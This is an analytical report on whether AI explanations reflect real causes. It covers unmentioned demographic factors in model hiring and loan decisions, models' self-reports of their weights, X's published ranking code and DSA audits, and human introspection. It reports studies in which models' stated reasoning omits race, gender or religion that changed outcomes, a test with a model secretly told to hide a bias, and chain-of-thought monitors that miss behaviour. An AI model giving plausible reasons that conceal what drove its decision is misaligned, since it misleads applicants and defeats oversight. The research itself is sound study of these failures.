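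The researchers flagged a pair when accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. Some flagged pairs may not show rationalisation, because reversing a question can also change which facts a model recalls.

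The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they come from questions with a right answer that can be reached by sound reasoning. There are reasonable arguments for and against a borderline CV, so a model can justify either decision without stating anything false.

### Factors that go unmentioned in hiring and lending

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs and changed only the signals of race and gender. Interview rates differed little between groups when the prompts were short and included a warning against bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

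The researchers searched the models' stated reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning mode, and at the 63 CVs for which changing the demographic signal had reversed its decision, and found no mention there either.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the search to factors that nobody had listed in advance. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. One language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the system produced a version of every application with the factor and a version without it, and recorded the tested models' decisions.

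A factor made the final list if it passed two tests. Reversals in one direction had to outnumber reversals in the other by more than chance would explain, and the reasoning had to cite the factor in no more than 30% of the reversed cases. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counted as citing it, so the test was lenient towards the models. These are some of the results:

| Decision | Model | Factor present | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
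|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Signs that the candidate is Black | +5.1 |
| Job interview | Gemma 3 27B | Signs that the candidate is female | +5.0 |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Spanish language ability | +4.0 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Signs of good English | +4.8 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | +3.7 |
| University place | QwQ-32B | Signs that the applicant is female | +6.0 |

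In one loan case, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions, but Claude treated it as an insurmountable problem in one and found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Either explanation would be adequate in a refusal or approval letter. Across all the reversed decisions in this test, religion appeared as a reason in 12.4% of responses.

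One weakness of the method is that a changed version may alter more than the intended factor. Another is that the confidence intervals for about a third of the listed effects include zero. But when the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, the method detected 85% of the planted biases, and it correctly filtered out every bias that the model stated openly.

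Such results describe groups, while a notice has to explain the decision about one person. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 loan applications with and without the religious sentence, and approves 60 only with it and 23 only without it. The net effect is 37 approvals, or 3.7 percentage points. But a model can give different answers to the same text, so some of the 83 reversals are due to chance, and a single pair of runs cannot show which applicants got a different result because of religion. The bank would know that its stated reasons were incomplete for some customers, but not which ones.

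Openness varies between models. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6% of ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok's reasoning described an applicant's background sometimes as an advantage and sometimes as irrelevant to the loan. A statement that a factor is irrelevant needs to be tested against the model's decisions. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, when asked, answered emphatically that gender should play no part in immigration decisions, but its actual choices slightly favoured women.

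An employer also cannot assume which way an unmentioned factor will affect a decision. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, which a recruiter might consider relevant. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), by contrast, only one of 14 models favoured names associated with White applicants. Those models answered with a single yes or no, so they would have had to give any reasons afterwards.

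*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs and found that they could still infer ethnicity from languages, and gender from hobbies and activities. Karvonen and Marks found the same with college affiliations. In open models, they also located the directions in the network's activity that track race and gender. When they shifted that activity to a neutral midpoint, the gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points, including those that came from colleges. This applies the internal test for inferred traits described earlier to real CVs, and the result suggests that inferred race had influenced the decisions.

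Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In one of Karvonen and Marks's setups, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt limited selection to the top 10%. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and made it worse in some models. If an employer screens with one-word answers and later prompts the model again for reasons, those reasons may therefore explain a different decision from the one it made.

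### What models can report accurately

Self-explanations are still worth something. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. The observer, another language model, sees a case and the first model's answer, and predicts its answer to a similar case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

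(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the score is 33%. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health, income and which employees are likely to resign. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 36.5%.

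To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. For the other families, it fell by 1.7 to 3 points. Models therefore seem to have some private information about their own decisions, but most of the explanations' benefit comes from reasons another capable model could have guessed.

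Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the two groups, it swerved to hit the men. Such failures did not cluster around protected characteristics. In the income task, changing education or occupation was more likely to produce a misleading explanation than changing sex or race. This suggests that models often describe poorly how they use ordinary, relevant facts, and it weakens the idea that their misleading explanations mainly conceal bias.

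Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, come closest to testing what a law on main parameters would need. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary customers, such as one who was buying a flat. Each customer cared about five attributes, with importance weights between −100 and 100 that the researchers drew at random. The training examples contained only choices, each favouring the option with the higher total

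w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

and never the importance weights themselves. The researchers then estimated the weights each model actually used from thousands of new choices, and asked it separately how much each attribute counted.

The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the same models scored close to zero without the training. The reports accounted for roughly 25% to 30% of the variation in the actual weights (the square of the correlation). Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, or 55% of the variation. It also improved reports about choices for which the researchers had instilled no preferences, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71.

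These were favourable conditions. Each decision depended on five named attributes whose effects added up, whereas a CV has no fixed list of attributes, and its parts interact. The reports also described a general policy, averaged over ten prompts, so they would suit a platform's terms and conditions better than a letter about one refusal. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning a preference may have made the matching description more likely as a side effect. Two earlier studies that Plunkett and colleagues build on also suggest that models can report on their own behaviour. One found that models could be trained to predict their own outputs better than other models could, and the other found that models trained on risky choices would describe themselves as risk-seeking.

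Written reasoning should be most reliable where the model needs it to reach the answer. Suppose an insurer's model assesses a €9,000 claim with a €500 excess and 80% cover, writes out (9,000 − 500) × 0.8 = 6,800, and then states the amount. A claimant can check each step, and changing a step would probably change the result. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this is why reasoning may be more trustworthy for hard problems than for CV screening, where a model can easily produce plausible justifications.

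Even reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can be incomplete. The insurer's model might treat the damage as a slow leak rather than a burst pipe because of how the claimant writes, and the arithmetic would look the same. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates cases in which the model needed its reasoning but a monitor could not detect the relevant behaviour in it. Some researchers think the hint tests are too harsh, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. That may be true when the hint only prompts a line of argument that the model then follows, but faithfulness in this sense is little help to an applicant if the hint was her sex.

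### Making the decision fit the explanation

An employer could change the decision to make the explanation true, rather than try to improve the explanation. Luo and colleagues propose a way to do this without access to the model's weights. The model first gives an answer and its reasons. A second model lists the facts in the input and deletes those the reasons did not credit. The first model then decides again, in a fresh session, from what is left. If a CV screener's explanation credits skills and experience but not gender, the screener makes its final decision without seeing the applicant's gender.

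On questions with planted hints, this raised the correlation between real and stated influence from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. The gains were smaller on questions about social groups, where the real influences are less obvious. For Qwen3.5-27B, the number of influential but unmentioned concepts in a sample of 100 questions fell from 12 to 6. It did not fall for the smaller Qwen model, because its explanations cited different facts each time, so the method kept deleting different things.

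The method does not address reasons that appear in the explanation but that the model did not use. It also treats each fact as separate from the others, so a hobby or college could still reveal a candidate's gender after the gender itself is deleted. Even if the employer used the language model only to fill in a table for a scorecard, gender could still affect any column that requires judgement, such as how much leadership a candidate has shown.

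### What a notice could truthfully claim

An employer that quotes a model's reasons could make several different claims about them, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim in the notice | Evidence the employer needs |
|---|---|
| The system produced these reasons with its decision | A stored copy of the original output |
| The reasons match the facts in your application | A check of each statement against the CV |
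| This fact counted against you | Repeated runs with that fact changed |
| These were the principal reasons | Repeated runs for the stated reasons and for other likely factors |
| Your sex or ethnicity played no part | Tests on this application, including indirect signs of either |

With the model's text alone, the employer can support only the first claim. The employer can easily support the second by checking the explanation against the CV, which catches real errors such as an overlooked qualification. But *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems that uses this check, notes that consistency with the CV does not establish what happened inside the model. Every justification in Karvonen and Marks's 63 reversed decisions could have passed the same check.

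Regulation B and the Colorado draft require the fourth claim. Shanklin and colleagues note that a credit notice cannot discourage discrimination if a lender can give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic. With a language model, this can happen without anyone at the bank intending or knowing about it.

A self-explanation can still be a good place to start, because it suggests which facts to test. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question. An employer that did the same for four stated reasons would need 250 runs, 50 for the original CV and 50 for each changed one, which is practical when a candidate disputes a rejection. If adding management experience cut the share of rejections from 90% to 20%, the employer could truthfully state in the notice that the lack of it counted heavily. To call it the main reason, the employer would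 also have to test factors missing from the model's explanation, and it can test only those that somebody thinks of.

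## Do platforms' published ranking parameters describe what the ranking does?

A platform can explain how it ranks posts or products more easily than an employer can explain why it rejected a CV, because people wrote part of the ranking formula. Engineers choose which user actions the system predicts and how much each one counts, so they can design the formula to have a few main factors. A neural network makes the predictions, which are as hard to explain as those of any other learned model.

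### From candidates to a score

X, formerly Twitter, is the best test case because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation for the current code, explains how the system builds the "For You" feed.

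The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. It finds the second group with two networks. One turns the user's history into a list of numbers u, and the other turns each post into a list v of the same length. The system keeps the posts with the highest values of u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts.

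A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, then reads the user's recent activity. For each post, it estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The system combines the estimates into a score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

The w's are ranking weights. Engineers set them in a configuration file, unlike the weights inside the network, which come from training. Actions that suggest a user dislikes a post have negative ranking weights.

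X published the working values of its ranking parameters in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists many of them. The table applies four of these values to a hypothetical user and two posts, using invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Ranking weight | Post A: chance | Post A: contribution | Post B: chance | Post B: contribution |
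|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.207 | | 0.179 |

Post A ranks first, but it would rank second if the ranking weight for replies were above about 5.9. The weight used to be 13.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). With that weight and everything else unchanged, post B would rank first, scoring 0.52 to post A's 0.29. The network's predictions are the same in both cases, so a weight that somebody chose determines the order.

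This part of the system works much like a credit scorecard. The score is a sum of contributions, and anyone who has the predictions and the ranking weights can calculate each one. Attribution methods that give different results when inputs interact would mostly give the same results here, given a fixed reference point. Unlike the facts on a scorecard, such as income, the 4% chance of a reply is a neural network's estimate, and the formula doesn't show why it is 4%.

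### Which parameter counts most

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the relative importance of their main parameters. Even if a platform publishes every ranking weight, a parameter's importance can be defined in several ways.

X's ranking weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. Reporting a post has a weight of −234, far larger in size than any other Antipov lists, while liking it has a weight of 0.5. The day after the release, X's developers added a note to the code to correct readers who had concluded from these weights that one report cancels out 468 likes. The chance of a report is on average less than a thousandth of the chance of a like. If the average chance of a like is p, likes add 0.5p to the average score and reports subtract less than 0.234p, so reports affect the average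 score less than likes do, despite their much larger weight.

A third measure, how much each term varies from post to post, may fit a ranking better than either of these. A term that is the same for every post cannot affect the order of the posts, however large it is. Calculating this variation requires the network's predictions for real users, which X has not published.

X can at least truthfully explain its ranking weights by saying that rare actions need large weights to have any effect. Because people chose those weights, a regulator can question them.

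However, the list is fairly long. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions. Many probably matter little. For example, the prediction of whether a user will open a photo has a ranking weight of 0.05, and the prediction of whether they will pause on a post has a weight of zero, although the predicted length of the pause does count.

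### What platforms call a main parameter

A published statement can describe a ranking system at several levels, and people control some of them more directly than others.

| Level | Example from X | What people decide | What training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Posts the user recently liked | Which data the network receives | How the network uses them |
| Predicted actions | Chance of a reply | Which actions to predict | The estimate for each user and post |
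| Ranking weights | 5 for a reply | The number | Nothing directly |
| Later adjustments | Multiplying by 0.75 for accounts the user doesn't follow | The rule and the number | Nothing directly |

Platforms have not settled on one level at which to define "main parameters". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared their definitions in the first audits under the Digital Services Act. TikTok defined them as "broad categories of signals", which places its disclosure at the level of inputs. Snap defined them as the "primary factors determining output", which could refer to any row of the table. Pinterest stayed close to the wording of the law, and YouTube and X did not define the term.

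*Navigating the Digital Services Act* (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024) examined what Instagram and TikTok published about their recommendations. Instagram had a separate "system card" for each part of the app, such as Reels or Stories, describing the signals that influence its recommendations. TikTok described its parameters in its Help Centre. Both companies linked to these explanations from their terms and conditions instead of including them there, which may not satisfy Article 27 of the Act. Both let users filter out certain words or hashtags, but neither let them change the parameters.

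Users can learn from a description of inputs what data a platform uses, but not what the platform is trying to get them to do. Two video services could both use viewing history, one to predict how long people will watch and the other to predict whether they will say they enjoyed the video. Their feeds might differ a great deal even if they listed the same signals.

### X's code up to 2025

X's first release, in March 2023, came with a separate document that gave ranking weights. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author had 150 times the weight of a like. By August 2026, the weight of an ordinary reply had fallen to 10 times that of a like.

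Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the next major release, from September 2025. It had about 615,000 lines of code, so they started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They also checked whether the system still used each component. They found 13 dead ends, places where working code depended on something X had not published.

X's published code had 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0, and X loaded the real values from elsewhere. With the published values, the weighted sum would be zero for every post. Readers could see which actions the system might reward, but not which ones it actually rewarded.

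Grok, X's language model, attaches labels to posts, including "spam", "low quality" and a score for "slop". The release contained the filters that use some of these labels, but not the labels' definitions or the prompts that produce them. A platform could truthfully list "content quality" as a main parameter without outsiders knowing how its model rates quality.

In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with paid blue checkmarks by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could read that rule and state it in a sentence. By 2025 these multipliers were gone or in code that no longer ran, but the ranking network still received the author's verification status as an input. The network may have learned to raise verified authors' posts a great deal, slightly or not at all. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the status switched on and off, but this requires access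 to the network.

Publishing more code can make a disclosure less accurate. The 2025 release contained three old pipelines that the feed no longer used, and these referred to 36 settings that the release did not define. One of these settings exempted verified authors from a rule about showing posts to non-followers. A reader who didn't check whether the code still ran could have reported the exemption as current. X also published a rewritten system in a new repository in January 2026, but its help pages refer to the old one, according to Bekavac and Mayer.

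### Hand-made rules in the 2026 system

X states in the new system's documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The transformer learns what is relevant from the user's history of likes, replies and other actions, instead of receiving many signals that engineers designed. If this description were complete, X would have very little to list besides that history and the predicted actions.

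But X's engineers have written many rules that apply outside the transformer. JOPR describes several that change a post's ranking weights or its score:

- Replies have a ranking weight of 20 instead of 5 when the post is an original one by someone the user follows and who follows them back.
- The system multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, or if the post is a reply or repost.
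- An author's later posts in the same feed lose part of their score.
- One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth place.
- A final step spreads out posts that resemble each other.

The penalty for repeated authors multiplies a post's score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of higher-ranked posts by the same author. An author's second-highest-ranked post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. An accurate explanation for why a user didn't see a post could therefore be that its author had posted too often that day.

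These rules can reverse the order the predictions produce. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.207 and post B 0.179. If the user doesn't follow the author of post A, its score falls to 0.155. Post B then moves ahead if it is an original post by someone the user follows. Whether the user follows the author is a factor anyone can understand, and a platform could state it exactly.

X's statement may still be true of the transformer's inputs, though even that is open to some doubt. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes a step in the ranking path that predicts the viewer's gender with a confidence score. Someone chose gender as a category, but the step's presence in the code doesn't show that it affects the order of posts.

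The researchers Engadget interviewed thought the January release did not offer transparency that would help them understand the platform. The August release added much of what had been missing, including the ranking weights and more of the filtering code. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, says outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. They can run small versions of the transformer, but not the one that ranks real feeds, because X has not published its trained weights. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, X also withheld Grok's prompts, some rule files and several of the cut-offs for restricting posts.

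Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, outsiders have to take X's word for the ranking weights.

### Numbers that keep moving

The ranking weights X published in August are already out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model's help, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. Relative to likes, the penalty became milder, because the weight for a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. A "not interested" predicted with certainty would have cancelled about 86 equally certain likes in August and about 79 in December. A user who saw only the "not interested" weight would wrongly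 conclude that the penalty had become harsher relative to likes.

Mick also reports that in November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, the system ignores predicted replies when it ranks a post with the relevant label, so the ranking weight of 5 or 20 has no effect and Grok's judgement that the author was fishing matters instead. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one of its switches is not in the public code.

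The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often adjust their ranking formulas, and that Twitter updated its file soon after the 2023 release. Terms and conditions stating that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like would have become inaccurate, although a general statement such as "we consider how likely you are to reply" would have stayed true.

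### What auditors checked

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits, which could in principle test whether a stated parameter is among the most significant. In the first round, auditors had no common standard for this. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook, noted that many of the obligations depended on "the audited provider's own legal determination, benchmark and/or definition". An auditor who accepts the company's definition of a main parameter is unlikely to conclude that the company has listed the wrong ones.

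The auditors' methods differed as well. Chapman's comparison covers five platforms:

| Platform | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Reviewed the system card and a sample of changes |
| Pinterest | Examined code and documentation to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snap | Took a sample of its recommender systems and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies |
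| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options |
| X | Planned substantive tests but did not carry them out, because the audit lacked the necessary resources |

YouTube's auditor came closest to testing what the system does, but its before-and-after comparison shows only that a setting has an effect, not that the listed parameters matter more than unlisted ones. To show that they matter more, an auditor would have to switch off listed and unlisted parameters one at a time and measure how much real feeds change. Chapman found little sign that auditors had used platform data of this sort, and asks whether they considered inputs, predictions or ranking weights at all when assessing which criteria were most significant.

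*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a later analysis of audit reports, found that the reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two platforms differently. It also criticises the audits for overlooking how users experience the controls, and warns that checks at a single point in time can miss wider problems.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for the deceptive design of its blue checkmark and for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned ranking. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into risks from Grok's deployment in the EU. It also extended its existing proceedings against X to examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks from its recommender systems, including the risks from switching to one based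 on Grok.

### Effects that no parameter mentions

Researchers have tested X's feed mostly to find out what it amplifies, rather than whether it matches the company's description. Bekavac and Mayer summarise several of these studies. Twitter's own researchers found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied. A 2024 study found that the default timelines of newly created accounts leaned right before the American presidential election. A randomised experiment found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to people on the other political side.

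Users would not have known to expect any of this from a complete and truthful list of predicted actions. These findings would not prove the list false, because a system that predicts replies and shares will favour one side without any political parameter if people reply to and share that side's posts more often. The 2025 code included a label for a post's political leaning, but according to a comment, X used it only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this.

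A list of parameters can be accurate and still omit the ranking's effects, which regulators most want to know about. The Digital Services Act covers these effects separately by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create. Code could help connect the listed parameters to these effects by showing whether a bias comes from the choice of candidates, the network's predictions, the ranking weights or a later adjustment.

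### Too general to be false

Critics object that many of these statements are too vague to be wrong. Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) warned of "transparency theater" before the rules applied, and gave the example of a platform telling users that it shows them something because they liked similar content. That would be true of almost any personalised feed. A list of "broad categories of signals" has the same weakness, since a platform could retrain its network and change what it optimises for without changing the list.

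Verfassungsblog proposes disclosing the measures that a system optimises for, as the German public broadcaster ZDF has done with formal definitions for its streaming service. This answers the objection well, because such statements are specific enough to be proved wrong. "A reply counts ten times as much as a like" was true of X in August 2026 but not in 2023, and anyone with the current settings can check it. A regulator that also had a sample of stored predictions could recalculate the feeds with different ranking weights and see what would change, without understanding the network that produced the predictions.

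Ordinary users would gain less, because knowing that replies have a ranking weight of 5 doesn't tell them why the network predicts they will reply to political arguments, or which of their past actions led to that prediction. They would probably get more use from the hand-made adjustments, such as the advantage for accounts they follow, because they can act on them. Exact numbers also help people who want to game the ranking, a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute raised about the 2023 release. Labels for posts that bait people into replying are one way to limit this gaming.

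Precise descriptions of a ranking system soon go out of date, so a platform could keep a vaguer, lasting description in its terms and conditions and publish a dated record of its predicted actions, ranking weights and adjustments alongside it. Someone would still have to compare that record with the running system. The Commission can already require very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems, and vetted researchers can request data that platforms don't publish. Both could use Bekavac and Mayer's 13 dead ends to decide what to ask for, such as the definitions of Grok's labels and the effect of a blue checkmark on a post's score.

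## Must a disclosed reason be the model's real cause?

A regulator can use X's ranking weights to recalculate a feed, but a user who wants to see fewer political arguments needs different information. Different readers of refusal notices also need different information. A law on reasons can require the cause of a model's output, a justification that someone can check against the rules, or information that helps a person contest or change the result. One sentence in a notice can sometimes provide all three, but often it can't.

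### Cause, justification and usable information

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An employer rejects an applicant because the job requires twelve months of relevant experience and the applicant's record shows four. Suppose a language model screened the application.

| Purpose of the notice | What it would state | What the employer needs |
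|---|---|---|
| Cause | The short experience led the model to reject you | Tests showing that this model's output depended on it |
| Justification | The job requires twelve months and you have four | A written rule, applied to everyone |
| Usable information | Our record shows four months; send proof if that is wrong | Knowledge of which facts the applicant can check or change |

The justification could be sound even if something else caused the model's output. The model might have responded to clumsy phrasing in the CV, but the applicant would still be eight months short on experience. Thornhill separates the factors that generated a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Only those factors depend on how the model works.

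To justify the rejection, the employer still needs a twelve-month rule that someone set and applied consistently. If the employer hired men with six months of experience, the rule was not the real reason for rejecting a woman with four. An investigator could discover this from hiring records without studying the network.

Learned models often have no such rule behind them. No lender decided that a certain mix of late payments and card debt disqualifies an applicant. At most, the lender could say that it refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% and that the model predicted a 14% risk for this applicant. If about 14% of similar borrowers did default, that would justify relying on the score, but it wouldn't explain the score.

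A disclosed reason can be usable without being a complete account of the cause. An applicant who learns that her record lists a debt she has repaid can correct it, even if the debt had only a small effect on her score. But the model must stay the same long enough for applicants to benefit from acting on the advice.

### How well people report their own reasons

A law that required the true cause to be disclosed would hold models to a standard that people often fail to meet. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

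They also describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen a different hint that didn't help anyone solve the problem. Everyone in that group credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

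Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In another of their experiments, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it thought it had increased that impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect as its readers reported. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested language models' explanations, in that an explanation borrowed from another model was nearly as informative as the model's own.

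Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself. A shopper might accurately report comparing the stockings' texture without knowing that position had affected the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but a rejected candidate would also want to know about the effect of position.

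Experiments on "choice blindness" seemed to show a deeper failure. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had people choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the experimenters used a card trick in three of the 15 trials to hand people the face they had rejected. In 87% of those trials, people did not notice the swap at the time. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had not chosen.

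In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each person's answers in a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the opinion they had just given.

More recent work suggests that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a version on a computer with colour photographs. The 41 participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they correctly identified 84% of them. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of it. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to those in the original experiment, people later identified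 only 29% of the swaps they had let pass.

These results make people seem more aware of their own choices, but they don't make stated reasons seem more reliable. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the swapped pictures. They had apparently justified choices they knew they hadn't made, because the situation seemed to call for it. An official who has to defend a decision made by a colleague or a computer may well do the same.

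Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge in ordinary choices. People made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People also reported their own weights more accurately than observers did after seeing all their choices.

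About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. In the tests by Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o reached about 0.75 after training in self-report. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the best results for language models are within the human range.

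The human evidence suggests that people report fairly accurately on named attributes they weigh deliberately, but badly on influences they think are irrelevant. A recruiter may know how much a candidate's experience counted but have no idea that the candidate's accent or place in the pile mattered. Discrimination law is largely concerned with the influences that people report badly.

### Why a person's stated grounds can be enough

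Courts generally work with the stated grounds for a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. Courts don't normally question officials about their private thoughts, but they can reject a stated reason that the evidence contradicts. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census after finding that it was contrived.

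A person's stated reasons commit them to something, which is one reason to treat people differently from models. An official who refuses a restaurant licence because the building has no fire exit can't easily refuse again once the owner has built one, and other restaurants can hold the official to the same standard. The reasons disclosed for a model's decision create no such commitment, and the next version may treat the same facts differently. But the company that uses the model can commit itself, for example by promising to approve anyone who, within six months, makes the changes listed in their refusal letter.

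A lawyer can also cross-examine a manager about why another candidate with the same gap in employment got the job, and a bad answer may expose the stated reason as false. Cross-examination works well for finding inconsistencies but less well for finding causes the witness doesn't know about. The psychologists Latané and Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson discuss, found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. They asked participants about this influence "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and participants kept denying it.

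A tester can run a model again on the same application with only the candidate's sex changed, to see whether its decision changes. No one can do this with a witness, so a model is easier to examine than a person in this respect, provided the company keeps the exact version and gives the tester access. Without that access, an applicant can't test the model and has no witness to cross-examine either.

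Scale is a stronger reason to demand more of models. One recruiter's dislike of career gaps affects the applicants that recruiter sees, and a colleague may feel differently. If a model screens 100,000 applications and an irrelevant factor reverses 2% of its decisions, 2,000 people get the wrong result for the same reason. The next employer they apply to may use the same model.

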